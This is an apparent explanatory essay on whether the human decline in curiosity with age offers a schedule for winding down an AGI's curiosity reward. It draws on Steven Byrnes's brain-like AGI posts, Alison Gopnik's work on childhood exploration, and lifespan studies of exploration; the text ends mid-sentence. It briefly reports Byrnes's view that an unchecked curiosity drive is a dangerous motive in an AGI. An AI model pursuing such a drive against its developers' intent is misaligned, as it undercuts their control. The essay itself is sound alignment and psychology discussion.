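# Does the human decline in curiosity with age tell us how to wind down an AGI's curiosity?

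## What would it mean to wind down an AGI's curiosity as a human life does?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can learn and act competently in most of the domains where humans can. Some AI safety researchers think that an AGI built on the principles of the brain would need, early in its training, a built-in reward for finding out new things, and that its programmers could remove the reward once the system is capable. Human life seems to offer a precedent, since children investigate almost everything within reach while adults mostly do what they already know how to do. How useful this precedent is depends on what exactly declines in people and whether the reasons for the decline apply to a machine.

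### Rewards and the curiosity drive

The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. In a chess program it may be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. Many such systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring later. This lets a chess program judge a move long before the game ends.

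A system that learns from rewards struggles when they are rare. Suppose the only reward in a large maze is at the exit. A system that begins by moving at random may wander for a very long time without any reward, and so have no reason to prefer one corridor over another. A curiosity drive helps by adding a part to the reward function that rewards new or surprising information for its own sake. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), a review of systems that learn over long periods, describes a version in which the reward is the system's own prediction error. The system predicts what will follow from its next action, acts, and receives a reward that grows with the size of its mistake. An unfamiliar corridor brings a large reward on the first visit and almost none on the twentieth, so the system moves on to corridors it cannot yet predict and eventually reaches the exit.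 According to the same review, researchers who built models of this kind were inspired by the way infants choose what to play with, so work on machine curiosity has drawn on child psychology before.

In symbols, the total reward at time *t* is

r = r_task + β(t) · r_curiosity

where r_task is the reward for the job that the programmers care about, r_curiosity is the reward for surprise, and β(t) is a weight that the programmers choose. To wind down the drive is to lower β(t) as training goes on, perhaps to zero. Engineers call a gradual reduction of this sort annealing, after the slow cooling of metal.

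### Byrnes's proposal

The suggestion that an AGI could outgrow its curiosity drive comes from AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who published a series of posts on "brain-like AGI" in 2022. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex and the cerebellum and learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at birth and become useful through experience. The smaller part, roughly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely built in and supplies the rewards, such as the badness of pain and the goodness of food when one is hungry. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write this smaller part by hand. Byrnes writes in the tenth post, *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), that the most important thing in that code would be the reward function.

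Byrnes calls the components of the reward function innate drives and distinguishes them from goals that a person could put into words. Wanting to get out of debt, for example, is not an innate drive, because nothing in the brainstem represents debt. That goal develops from innate drives and a great deal of learning. Most human drives, including sympathy, disgust and the fear of spiders, seem to him unnecessary for intelligence. Curiosity is one of the few he expects any AGI of this type to need, because curiosity rewards have proved essential to good performance in some machine learning problems and humans appear to have such a drive too. He does not think curiosity would be enough, because a system with only that drive might spend eternity running Rule 110, a very simple program that generates endlessly intricate patterns, and never look at the outside world. He would therefore add a drive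 to attend to such things as human speech, which may also matter only at the start.

The case for eventually removing the curiosity drive rests on the example of an AGI that already knows a lot about the world and itself, and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It will run experiments, read about unfamiliar materials and follow up results that surprise it. None of this requires surprise to be rewarding in itself. The AGI has learned from experience that seeking information helps it get inventions to work, so it does so for the sake of the solar cell. This is instrumental curiosity, and from the outside it may look exactly like the innate kind. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, makes much the same distinction between the drive and the useful behaviour in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

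A system that starts from scratch cannot have instrumental curiosity at the beginning of training, because it has not yet learned that exploration tends to be useful. Something outside the learned part of the system has to push it towards new experience until it has enough evidence of this to explore by itself. Byrnes therefore treats curiosity as a bootstrapping problem, in which the drive gets learning started and what the system has learned then motivates exploration instead.

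Byrnes says only that the system "probably" does not need the drive once it is competent, and that programmers can "probably" turn it off. In the tenth post he goes a little further and argues that turning it off should eventually make the system more capable, as well as remove a motive he regards as dangerous. His argument is limited to systems that start out ignorant. A developer who began with a model already trained on human text would have much less need for curiosity to get learning started. Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, and he warns against applying conclusions about them to brain-like AGI.

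### Childhood as a period of exploration

The solar-cell example doesn't depend on how people age. That part of the analogy comes from developmental psychology, especially the work of Alison Gopnik at the University of California, Berkeley. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) starts with the question of why evolution would favour children who are so helpless and need so much energy. Chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but human children don't until at least 15, even in foraging societies. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20% for an adult's.

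Her answer starts from the tension between exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value, and exploitation, which means using the option that looks best now. A diner faces this tension when choosing between a reliable restaurant and an unknown one. The reliable restaurant guarantees a good meal but teaches the diner nothing, while the unknown one may disappoint or be better than anything the diner has tried. No general recipe solves this problem in a complicated world, but workable strategies tend to begin with exploration and shift gradually towards exploitation, because the learner comes to know more and has less time left to use what it finds.

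Gopnik proposes that humans follow this strategy over a lifetime. Because parents, grandparents and other carers feed and protect them, children can get by while being impulsive, unfocused and bad at planning. These traits make children poor at getting things done, but also expose them to more of the world. As adults, they use what they learned. Since the same person explores and later benefits, nobody can free-ride on someone else's exploration, as could happen if a society divided the two roles between people.

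The order is not inevitable. Chickens hatch with elaborate but narrow skills, use them competently from the start, and mature fast. Gopnik expects that pattern to work well in stable surroundings, and a long exploratory childhood to work better where conditions vary and the range of possible behaviour is large. On her account, then, the value of early exploration depends on the world the learner will meet afterwards, and an analogy with machines would have to respect that.

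### Simulated annealing

In her 2019 talk *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik called childhood "evolution's way of doing simulated annealing". Simulated annealing is a computer science method for finding a good solution among a vast number of candidates, such as a short route for a delivery van with 50 stops.

The procedure starts with some route, good or bad, and proposes a small random change, for instance swapping two stops. If the new route is shorter, the program adopts it. If the new route is longer by an amount Δ, the program may adopt it anyway, with probability

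exp(−Δ/T)

where T is the temperature, a number that the program lowers step by step. Take a change that makes the route 2 km longer. At a temperature of 10 the program accepts it with probability exp(−0.2), about 82%. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability is exp(−4), about 1.8%. Early on, in other words, the program wanders almost freely, and by the end it accepts hardly anything except improvements.

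A program looking for a short route should sometimes accept a longer one, because a search that takes only improvements tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a route that no single swap can shorten even though a very different route would be far better. Accepting longer routes early on gives the program a chance to escape, and cooling later lets it settle. Cooling need not happen only once. Gopnik notes in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for fellow psychologists, that some of the most effective techniques in computer science cycle repeatedly between exploring and exploiting. In the discussion after Gopnik's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that annealing procedures typically raise the temperature again from time to time, and asked whether adolescence might be one of these reheatings. Gopnik replied that flexibility about physical problems does decline with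 age, dropping around school age and again in adolescence, but that flexibility about social problems peaks in adolescence. If childhood is annealing, then, its temperature does not fall steadily.

The shared word "annealing" hides a difference between this method and Byrnes's proposal. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.5, the program still seeks a shorter delivery route, and only its tolerance of setbacks changes. Lowering β(t) changes the goal itself, because the system places less value on surprise for its own sake, until it places none on it when β(t) reaches zero.

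### Three settings that "annealing" can refer to

At least three things can decrease as a system matures: how much weight it gives to curiosity, how randomly it chooses and how fast it learns. A small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a system can open one of two doors. Door A has given 5 units of task reward every time. The system has never opened door B and estimates that it would give 4, but would also receive 3 units of curiosity reward for opening it. Door B actually gives 8 units of task reward.

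Here the weight on curiosity, β, determines which door the system opens. With β at 1, door B has a total value of 4 + 3 = 7, which is more than door A's 5, so the system deliberately opens B. With β at 0, door B is worth only 4, so the system stays with A.

Suppose β stays at 0 but the system chooses with some randomness, under a common rule that makes the options it rates higher more likely but never certain. At a temperature of 2 it opens door B about 38% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.2 less than 1% of the time. At the higher temperature, the system can find the better door by chance, even though it places no value on finding things out.

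The rate of learning matters once door B is open. Many learning rules move an estimate some fraction of the way towards the observed result. If the fraction is one half, the system's estimate for B rises from 4 to 6, and from then on it chooses B for the task reward alone. If the fraction is one tenth, the estimate rises only to 4.4, and the system goes back to A even though B is better.

A system that can plan may still open door B when β is 0 and its choices are hardly random. If it expects to choose between doors a thousand more times, and has learned elsewhere that unopened doors sometimes hold large rewards, it risks little by trying B once and could gain much more over the later choices. This is the same kind of curiosity as the solar-cell inventor's. Exploration can also decline while β stays constant, because the curiosity reward for a door fades as its contents become predictable.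 Once the system has opened every door and learned what is behind each, it has little reason left to explore. An observer who sees only that the system opens fewer new doors than it used to cannot tell which of these changes is responsible.

Byrnes means β, since he writes about turning off a drive in the reward function. He does not propose to stop the system from learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats the rate of learning as a separate question and distinguishes two learning algorithms. One learns facts about the world, such as the name of Uganda's capital. The other updates desires in response to reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Byrnes considers pausing the second in selected situations to defend against certain kinds of misbehaviour, but he rules out switching off the first, because an AGI must keep learning how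 the world works to get anything important done.

Engineers already lower β gradually in narrow settings. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and added a bonus for answers that the model had rated improbable. They multiplied the bonus by a weight that typically falls during training, and they capped it at a fraction of the task reward so that it could reduce any penalty for a wrong answer but not turn it into a gain. Training with curiosity bonuses raised scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by about 3 points over standard training. That result supports having a curiosity reward but gives little evidence about the value of removing one.

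*AlphaSAGE* (2025) directly compares constant weights, a linear decline and an exponential decline in a system that searches for formulas to predict share prices. On a Chinese share index, the linear decline did best, with a correlation of 0.079 between forecasts and actual returns. The exponential decline reached 0.075, and the constant weights did worse than both. The declining schedules lowered the weight on a second term along with the weight on novelty, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the novelty weight alone. The result modestly supports the idea that a curiosity reward can stop being useful during one training run on one task. It does not show whether a general system could do without the reward permanently.

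### What the experiments on children measure

The developmental evidence bears mostly on the other two settings. In one of Gopnik's experiments, children and adults watched a box that lit up when the right blocks were placed on it. Some saw evidence that single blocks lit the box, and others saw evidence that only combinations did. Both age groups initially thought combinations less likely. When tested with new, ambiguous blocks, children and adults did equally well if the earlier evidence had favoured single blocks, but children did substantially better if it had favoured combinations. Gopnik attributes the children's advantage to a broader search through possible explanations, which resembles a higher temperature. She also observes that general assumptions harden as experience confirms them, so the adults' prior knowledge may have held them back as well as their way of searching.

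A second experiment is closer to the two doors. Participants could put blocks on a machine, where some earned a reward and others brought a loss. The rule combined two features: black striped blocks brought a loss, but white striped and black spotted ones earned a reward. Adults who had suffered one loss tended to assume a simpler rule, such as "all black blocks are bad", so they avoided every such block and never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the true rule. The children may have been more curious, but their choices alone don't show this. A child who keeps trying blocks may value finding out (β), choose more erratically (temperature) or draw a weaker lesson from a single loss (learning rate).

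Work on rats hints more strongly that the reward itself differs with age. Gopnik cites an experiment in which young rats approached a signal that led to a shock rather than one that gave them no information, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were most likely to do this when their mother was present, and a later study found a similar pattern in preschool children. An animal that accepts pain for information behaves as though it values information. But the experiment shows a preference and does not isolate the reward weight that produces it.

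Findings about the brain concern plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things, which corresponds most closely to the rate of learning. Young brains form many new connections. Later, the brain strengthens the connections it uses and prunes others, and the prefrontal cortex gains control over other areas. Gopnik does say that young animals are more motivated to explore, and she includes curiosity in the pattern. But neither the experiments she describes in detail, which measure choices and hypotheses, nor the neuroscience, which measures wiring, gives an estimate of a human β(t).

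### The argument from analogy

With these distinctions in place, the argument from human life to AGI can run as follows.

1. People become less curious as they pass from childhood into adulthood.
2. What falls is the reward that new information brings in itself, the human counterpart of β(t), and not merely the randomness of people's choices or the speed at which they learn.
3. The fall is good for them, because exploration pays less for someone who already knows a lot and has limited time left to use new discoveries.
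4. The same reasons apply to an AGI late in its training.
5. An AGI with its curiosity drive turned down would remain capable and would be safer than one with the drive still in place.

Programmers should therefore lower β(t) as an AGI matures, with the human life course as a rough guide to the schedule.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Byrnes argues only for its last step, using the solar-cell example. He mentions human curiosity only as a sign that an AGI will need the drive, so his argument would still hold if adults turned out to be as curious as children. Human development could add a working example of the transition and some evidence about its timing, which Byrnes thinks programmers might otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

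Gopnik is explaining why childhood evolved. Her 2019 talk recommends children as a model for artificial intelligence, but as a way to improve learning, and she would like to see computers that go out and play. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis asked her there whether a machine that inherited everything earlier machines had learned would need a radically different annealing schedule. She answered that a perfect transfer would be a mistake and that each generation should add fresh noise, though she also wanted somebody to work out the computer science. Neither raised the safety of such a machine. Dai and colleagues also invoke childhood, but only to explain why a learner should have a curiosity bonus at all. They justify the bonus's shrinking weight separately, as a shift towards what already works while the model settles.

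The essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, by the writer Gwern, comes closest to the combined argument. It links curiosity to lifespan, on the grounds that an animal must live long enough for learning to be worth the effort, and it mentions in passing that the young are much more curious than the old. But in Gwern's view, artificial systems may never need a curiosity drive that would have to be wound down, because they can pool their experience and have no individual lifetime within which learning must prove worthwhile.

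## Do adults become less curious?

Most people think the young are more curious than the old, which could mean that they explore more, that they find information more rewarding, or both. Psychologists' experiments mostly show that children explore more than adults. The results are much less consistent on whether information becomes more or less rewarding with age, and among adults the trend reverses depending on how researchers ask the question.

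### The fall in exploration during childhood

*Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026) cites seven studies for the claim that children and adolescents explore more broadly and more randomly than adults. One of them, *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023), had 281 participants aged 5 to 55, an unusually wide range.

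Each player saw a grid of 64 covered tiles and had 25 choices. Each choice earned points, either by opening a new tile or by returning to one already opened. Neighbouring tiles were worth similar amounts, so a player who found a high-scoring tile could expect to find others nearby.

Children aged five and six earned more than they would have by choosing at random, but they seldom went back to a good tile, preferring to open a new one beside the one they had just chosen. Their average earnings per choice fell as a round went on, even though a player who has found a good tile can keep choosing it. Older players opened fewer tiles, yet the best one they found was usually worth more. Giron and colleagues therefore describe the young children as overexploring, at least in this game.

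To find out what had changed, the researchers fitted a model of choice with three adjustable numbers to each player's decisions. One of them, generalization, sets how far a good tile raises the player's expectations of the tiles around it. Another is a weight on uncertainty, which enters the value of every tile:

value = expected points + w × uncertainty

Uncertainty is the standard deviation of the player's estimate, which is roughly how far off the estimate is likely to be. The weight the player gives it is w. A player with a high w seeks out the tiles they know least about, which psychologists call directed exploration. The remaining number, the temperature, makes choices more random without favouring those tiles.

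All three numbers changed quickly in childhood. Generalization rose until about age 13, the weight on uncertainty fell steeply until about 9, and the temperature fell until about 8. The researchers detected no further change in any of them after those ages. Players also became more alike as they got older. Young children overexplored in many different ways, while adults used similar strategies that earned high scores.

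Of the three numbers, w most resembles the curiosity weight β(t), because both make an unknown option more attractive. But a player with 25 choices may open an uncertain tile because it could be the best on the grid, which is instrumental curiosity. The model cannot separate this motive from pleasure in finding out. A child's w could fall because either motive weakened, so the fall does not show that information became less rewarding in itself.

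Giron and colleagues also tested whether growing up resembles simulated annealing. They calculated the average earnings for a million combinations of the three numbers, then ran several search algorithms that started from the values of the five- and six-year-olds and looked for a better combination. The cooling applied to this search for a strategy, not to the play within a game. The most successful algorithm followed much the same path as human development through childhood, but the two diverged in adolescence. No algorithm found a combination that reliably earned more than those of adults aged 25 to 55.

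Adults settled on a lower weight on uncertainty than the most successful algorithm, but this didn't reduce their scores. The researchers suggest that tracking uncertainty takes mental effort, so people may benefit from doing less of it. If so, the weight people settle on partly reflects a limit on mental effort that may not apply to a computer.

### A plateau above zero

A drive that declines and then levels off is very different from one that somebody has switched off. Suppose a player knows a tile that pays 60 points and expects 50 from one unopened tile and 40 from another, with an uncertainty of 20 for each. A child who gives uncertainty a weight, w, of 1.5 values the unopened tiles at 80 and 70, and prefers both to the known one. An adult with a w of 0.6 values them at 62 and 52, and opens only the first. With a w of zero, the values are 50 and 40, and the player leaves the known tile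 only by chance. These weights are invented, but they illustrate how an adult can explore much less than a child and still give up a certain reward for an uncertain one.

The evidence that adults keep such a bonus comes from comparing two versions of the model. The researchers analysed the logarithm of w, which exists only for positive numbers, so a positive estimate would mean little by itself. They therefore also fitted a version with w fixed at zero, and it predicted people's choices less well. The full model was clearly better in every age group except the five- and six-year-olds, whose choices were harder to predict with any model. The version without the bonus reproduced the adults' scores fairly well but was wrong about which tiles they chose.

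Orangutans, which are close relatives of ours, show a much more complete decline in exploration than anything in the human data. *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports that the hourly rate at which young orangutans explored objects peaked at around two years of age and was close to zero by the time they were weaned, at 7 to 8.5 years. Even this does not prove that a drive disappeared, since an orangutan that has already handled most of the objects in its forest has little left to investigate.

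The human plateau is less certain for the later years than for the earlier ones. The oldest of the grid study's seven age groups covers ages 25 to 55 and has at most 50 people. The participants came from Western, industrialized countries, where a relatively safe childhood may encourage exploration. All the estimates come from one kind of game, and Giron and colleagues point out that other tasks would favour other values.

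### Novelty and uncertainty

An unopened tile is both new and uncertain, so we can't tell from the grid which of these attracts children. Nussenbaum and colleagues separated the two in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, using a game in which 122 people aged 8 to 27 searched for coins hidden by imaginary creatures. Each creature used three hiding places, one that the player had never seen and two that had appeared with earlier creatures. The players knew that each creature had its own favourite places, so what they had learned about earlier creatures didn't help them find the current one's coins. A familiar place therefore began each round as uncertain as a new one, and became less uncertain as the player tried it.

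On every turn the player chose between two of the three places. When both had nearly the same expected payoff, only novelty or uncertainty could influence the choice, so those are the revealing turns.

| Age group | Chose the more novel place | Chose the more uncertain place |
|---|---|---|
| Children, 8–12 | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Adolescents, 13–17 | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults, 18–27 | 58.3% | 41.9% |

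The preference for novelty was nearly the same at every age, but adults tended to avoid uncertainty, while children were close to indifferent to it. The children did notice the uncertainty, because they took longer to respond when they picked an uncertain place. A further analysis found that adults and adolescents disliked uncertainty most in familiar places, which suggests that novelty made it more tolerable.

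This matters because the argument from analogy depends on the reward for new information falling with age. Liking things because they are new is the human tendency most like a curiosity drive, and in this experiment it stayed level from age 8 to 27. Nussenbaum and colleagues conclude that differences in how much people value novelty cannot fully explain why children explore more. A programmer copying the change they observed would leave the novelty bonus alone and add a penalty for choosing options with uncertain rewards, increasing that penalty with age.

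The results do not fully agree with those from the grid, where adults still gave uncertainty a positive weight and the weight stopped falling at about age nine. In the coin game, adults gave uncertainty a negative weight, and the aversion was still growing between adolescence and adulthood. Differences between the games may explain some of this. In the grid, one look at a tile showed roughly what it was worth, and the player could return to it many times. In the coin game, it took several tries to learn how often a place held a coin, and each creature stayed for only 15 turns, so players had little time to use what they learned. The researchers raise the possibility that adults were responding sensibly to that limit and children were ignoring it.

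The youngest players in the coin game were eight, and most of the decline that Giron and colleagues measured is over by that age. The experiment therefore could not have detected a sharp drop in the taste for novelty itself between five and eight.

### Trait curiosity and state curiosity

Neither experiment included anyone over 55. Studies of later life more often ask people how curious they are, measuring trait or state curiosity. Trait curiosity is a person's general tendency to be curious, which researchers measure with questionnaires about habits and preferences. State curiosity is how curious a person feels about a particular thing at a particular moment.

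Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, measured trait and state curiosity in the same people. After a pilot study with 193 participants, they recruited 1,218 adults in the United States, aged 20 to 84, for the main study through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To measure trait curiosity, they asked participants to rate how often each of ten statements applied to them, such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas", on a scale from 1 to 4. To measure state curiosity, they had participants read 63 trivia questions, such as what is added to white sugar to make brown sugar, and rate their curiosity about each answer from 1 to 10 before seeing it. The researchers excluded the questions each participant had guessed correctly, since people may be less curious about what they already know.

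Older participants described themselves as less curious in general, with a correlation of −0.18 between age and trait curiosity, but were more curious about the trivia, with a correlation of 0.16. The pilot showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.29 and 0.16. Both trends remained when the researchers controlled for gender, race, education and income.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.16 or 0.18 means age accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people. On the fitted lines, a 70-year-old scores about 0.3 points lower than a 20-year-old on the four-point trait scale, and about one point higher on the ten-point trivia scale. Curiosity about the trivia seems to have been lowest in middle age and highest in old age, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

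Whatley and colleagues suggest that older people look for new information less often, but are more curious about the answer once they encounter a question, because they can connect it to more of what they already know. They cite a 2024 experiment by Fastrich and colleagues in which participants searched for information freely. Younger adults preferred to explore completely new topics, while older adults preferred to learn more about topics they already knew. On this account, adults mainly become more selective in their curiosity rather than less curious.

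The trivia data only partly support this explanation. Older participants guessed slightly fewer answers correctly than younger ones and were clearly less confident in their guesses. They may still have known more about the general subjects, such as history or food, but the study did not measure that separately.

The study is also cross-sectional, meaning it compares people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they age. Participants born in 1940 and 2000 differ in schooling and habits as well as age, so age may not explain all of the difference in their curiosity. Few studies follow people over time, but Whatley and colleagues report that these suggest a decline in information seeking, which may differ between men and women.

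Trivia may also suit older people better than other material, although an earlier study found that curiosity about magic tricks rises with age too. Participants saw every answer whatever rating they gave, so a high rating required no extra effort. Someone who rates a question 8 out of 10 might still not bother to look up the answer. The experiment measures how much people want information they are about to get anyway, while the trait questionnaire comes closer to measuring whether they would seek it out.

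### Interest and the discomfort of not knowing

The trait questionnaire also mixes two kinds of curiosity. The statement about enjoying new ideas measures what psychologists call interest curiosity, which is driven by the pleasure of learning. Another statement, about spending hours on a problem because "I can't rest without the answer", measures deprivation curiosity, which is driven by the discomfort of not knowing. Whatley and colleagues averaged all ten items, so the overall decline they found could come from either kind.

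*Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) measured interest and deprivation separately. It compared 80 adults with an average age of 20 and 80 with an average age of 71. On scales from 5 to 20, the older group scored slightly higher on interest (16.1 against 15.2) and considerably lower on deprivation (10.0 against 12.7). The older adults were also more curious about trivia questions, as in the larger American study. But they had on average almost three more years of education, and they were more open to experience, a trait that tends to decline after 65 in studies that follow people over time, so they were probably more curious than most people their age.

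*Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age* (Sobczak, Steiger and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that used a German version of a similar questionnaire. In the first, with 54 people, younger and older adults reported similar levels of interest curiosity, but the older adults reported less deprivation curiosity. In the second, with 81 people, deprivation curiosity was again slightly lower in the older group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the third, an online survey of 196 people aged 19 to 82, neither kind of curiosity was related to age.

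People of different ages also define curiosity differently. Hirsch, Virk and colleagues (2026), in *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity*, asked 75 younger and 80 older adults what the word meant to them. More than 90% of both groups described enjoyable exploration, but 45% of the younger adults also described a need or compulsion to know, compared with 10% of the older ones. Older adults mentioned curiosity about other people more often (44% against 24%) and almost never mentioned thrills or risk. These definitions don't measure what people feel, and the same researchers found no age difference in deprivation (the need to know) when they used a questionnaire with five types of curiosity. They also suspect that people of all ages believe curiosity fades, and that older adults may rate themselves lower as a result.

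In all these comparisons, older adults showed as much interest as younger ones, or more. Their deprivation was lower in two of the five questionnaire samples and about the same in the other three, so a decline in deprivation with age is plausible but far from established.

Programmers could build a similar distinction into a machine's reward function by rewarding the system whenever it learns something or penalizing it for as long as a question remains open. Either would make it look for answers, but the penalized system would keep losing reward over questions it could not settle. If older people do become less curious in any way that these questionnaires measure, the decline is more likely to be in their equivalent of the penalty.

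### How older adults choose

Questionnaires depend on people's views of themselves, so it helps to have experiments in which older adults choose between options. Researchers often use games with two or more slot machines, known as bandit tasks. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, gave one to almost 300 younger and older adults. Each game began with four plays fixed by the researchers, after which the player had either one free choice or six. In some games, three of the fixed plays were on one machine and one was on the other. Choosing the machine played only once then gave more information, because the player knew less about it.

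Older adults chose the less familiar machine less often than younger adults did, whether they had one free choice or six. In games with one free choice, players can't use what they learn about the machine, so instrumental curiosity gives them no reason to choose the less familiar one. Of all the results on ageing, the age difference in these games comes closest to showing that information itself becomes less rewarding. But the less familiar machine also has the less predictable payout, so older adults may have avoided it because they dislike uncertainty, even if they value information as much as ever.

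Older adults could still tell when information was useful. Like younger adults, they sought more of it when they had six choices ahead of them, but the randomness of their choices increased less. Phelps and colleagues used response times to investigate why, and concluded that older adults wait for more evidence before choosing. This caution lowers the temperature (the randomness of choices) without changing what a person finds rewarding.

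The older group explored less but played about as well, picking the better machine 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the younger group. Young adults in earlier versions of this task often gave information more weight than the best strategy would, so giving it somewhat less weight may be an improvement.

*Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* also reports less directed exploration in older adults, in a game where people draw cards from several decks and learn which ones pay. The average weight on exploration was 0.54 for older players and 0.94 for younger ones. But players within each group varied so much that age would be a poor guide to how much a person explored. Older and younger players again performed equally well.

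Blanco, Love and colleagues (2016) found a different result in *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline*. Their game has two options, one of which always pays 10 points more than the other. On each turn, the worse option has a 7.5% chance of jumping by 20 points and becoming the better one. Players see only the payoff of the option they choose, so they can discover a jump only by trying the option that seemed worse. Older and younger adults both tried that option on about 17% of turns.

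The older adults chose the better option on 66% of turns, compared with 70% for the younger ones, and the analysis suggested that the two groups used different strategies. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the rules that governed the jumps, and older adults did worse under some rules but not others. Blanco and colleagues think that long experience had taught the older players to expect patterns. In the first experiment, a jump was no more likely after a long wait than after a short one, but in daily life a change often does become more likely the longer one waits. For example, milk that was fresh yesterday is more likely to be sour today if it is two weeks old than if it is two days old.

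One plausible reason for the conflict is that exploring stays useful for longer in one game than in the other. The slot machines kept the same average payout throughout a game, so a player soon knew enough to choose well. In the jumping game, what a player learned went out of date, so a player who stopped exploring would eventually be stuck with the worse option. Older adults seem able to keep exploring as much as younger adults when the situation requires it.

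### A faithful copy of the human schedule

No single study measures curiosity in the same way from early childhood to old age. Anyone who wants to use the human schedule as a model has to combine results from different games and questionnaires, and it is uncertain how those results fit together. Even so, the combined pattern looks quite unlike a single curiosity weight that falls gradually to zero.

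A faithful copy of the human pattern would start with a high temperature and a large bonus for uncertainty, reduce both steeply, and then hold them at a lower level. In people the steep decline is over by about age nine, little more than a tenth of the way through an 80-year life. That fraction doesn't carry over to a training run, because a year of childhood has no fixed equivalent in training steps. The shape of the decline is more informative than its timing. When Giron and colleagues tried different cooling schedules in their search for good strategies, those that cooled quickly at the start generally did better than a linear one. Like Axelrod, they think the temperature may rise again in adolescence, which a single-player game would miss if the rise mainly affected social learning.

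Copying the human pattern would leave the novelty bonus unchanged, at least from the stage that corresponds to an eight-year-old. This finding fits the analogy least well, because a novelty bonus is just the sort of reward that programmers would be winding down. If the copy extended into old age, it might reduce the bonus for uncertainty slightly further, or add a growing penalty for unpredictable payoffs. It might also reduce the penalty for unanswered questions, though the evidence for that is weaker.

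A single β(t) could not reproduce the selectivity of older adults. The system would need different weights for different subjects, so that its curiosity could fall for unfamiliar subjects while holding steady or growing for familiar ones. Someone who counted the new topics it took up would then think it less curious, even though asking it about a topic it knew would suggest the opposite.

People do become less curious as they grow up in the sense that they explore less, and most of that change happens in childhood. There is little evidence that information itself becomes less rewarding before the age of 30. For later life, the evidence comes mainly from the slot-machine games with one free choice, and a growing dislike of uncertainty could explain those results just as well. None of these studies found a normal stage of human life at which curiosity is absent, so a programmer who wants to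 lower β(t) all the way to zero needs an argument, like Byrnes's, that does not depend on human precedent.

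## Why do people explore less as they grow up and grow old?

Whether the human decline in exploration is a good guide for machines depends on what causes it. If people explore less because they already know a lot, an AGI that knows a lot has the same reason to explore less, but it doesn't if the cause is that human brains wear out. Gopnik's reasons for exploring early suggest two possible causes, which are that people know more as they get older and have less time left. People could also explore less because their brains age, or because they now provide for themselves, and often for children, whereas their parents once fed and protected them.

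Any of these causes could work in two ways. People may be responding to their situation, as a tourist does when she spends her last evening at the restaurant she liked best. Or natural selection may have favoured an innate schedule that lowers exploration with age whatever the person's situation, as a young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has lived through a winter. Only the innate schedule would resemble a programmer's lowering of β(t), the weight on the curiosity reward, because people who are responding to their situation will explore again when it changes.

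### Knowing more

People learn more about the world as they age, so the effects of knowledge and age are hard to separate. In *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, Harhen and colleagues found one way that a better understanding of the world could, by itself, reduce exploration. In their game, 252 people aged 8 to 25 dug for gems on a series of planets. Each dig on a planet yielded fewer gems than the last. Players could leave whenever they liked, but flying to a new planet took much longer than digging, and they could never return. Nobody told them that there were three types of planet. On a rich planet, four digs might yield 100, 83, 65 and 53 gems, and on a poor one, 100, 18, 4 and 1.

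Children and adolescents left planets sooner than adults did, and so visited more of them. The researchers fitted a model to each player's decisions to estimate how many types of planet the player distinguished. Younger players seemed to treat all planets as one type. Someone who does this expects a rich planet to run out about as fast as an average one, and leaves while it is still good. Older players told the types apart and stayed longer on the rich planets. If the model is right, older players explored less because they distinguished more types of planet, which doesn't require any change in what players found rewarding.

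In this game, players' skill at working out how an unfamiliar world is organized improved with age. Facts accumulated over a lifetime are a different kind of knowledge, but they could have a similar effect, since the more good options a person knows, the less likely an unknown one is to beat them. *From exploration to exploitation* (Spreng and Turner, 2021), a review of research on later life, treats accumulated knowledge as central for this reason. It describes a parallel in science, where discoveries that depend on abstract new ideas tend to come early in life and those that draw on long experience tend to come later, by some estimates more than 20 years later.

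### The horizon task

In a game, it is easier to change how much time players have left than how much they know. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) used the two-slot-machine game that Phelps and colleagues later gave to older adults. Psychologists call it the horizon task, because a player's horizon is the number of choices still to come. The participants were 31 students aged 18 to 24, and each played 320 games. In every game one machine paid more on average than the other, but single payouts varied, so one play was not enough to tell which. Half the games had one free choice after the four fixed plays and half had six, and the player could see from the start how long the game would be.

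The fixed plays control what players know before they choose freely. In an ordinary gambling game, players choose the machine that seems better, so they also learn more about it. This makes it hard to tell whether they avoid the other machine because it paid badly or because they know little about it.

Wilson and colleagues analysed the first free choice of each game. Leaving aside any preference for the left or right side of the screen, the probability of choosing the less familiar machine in their model is

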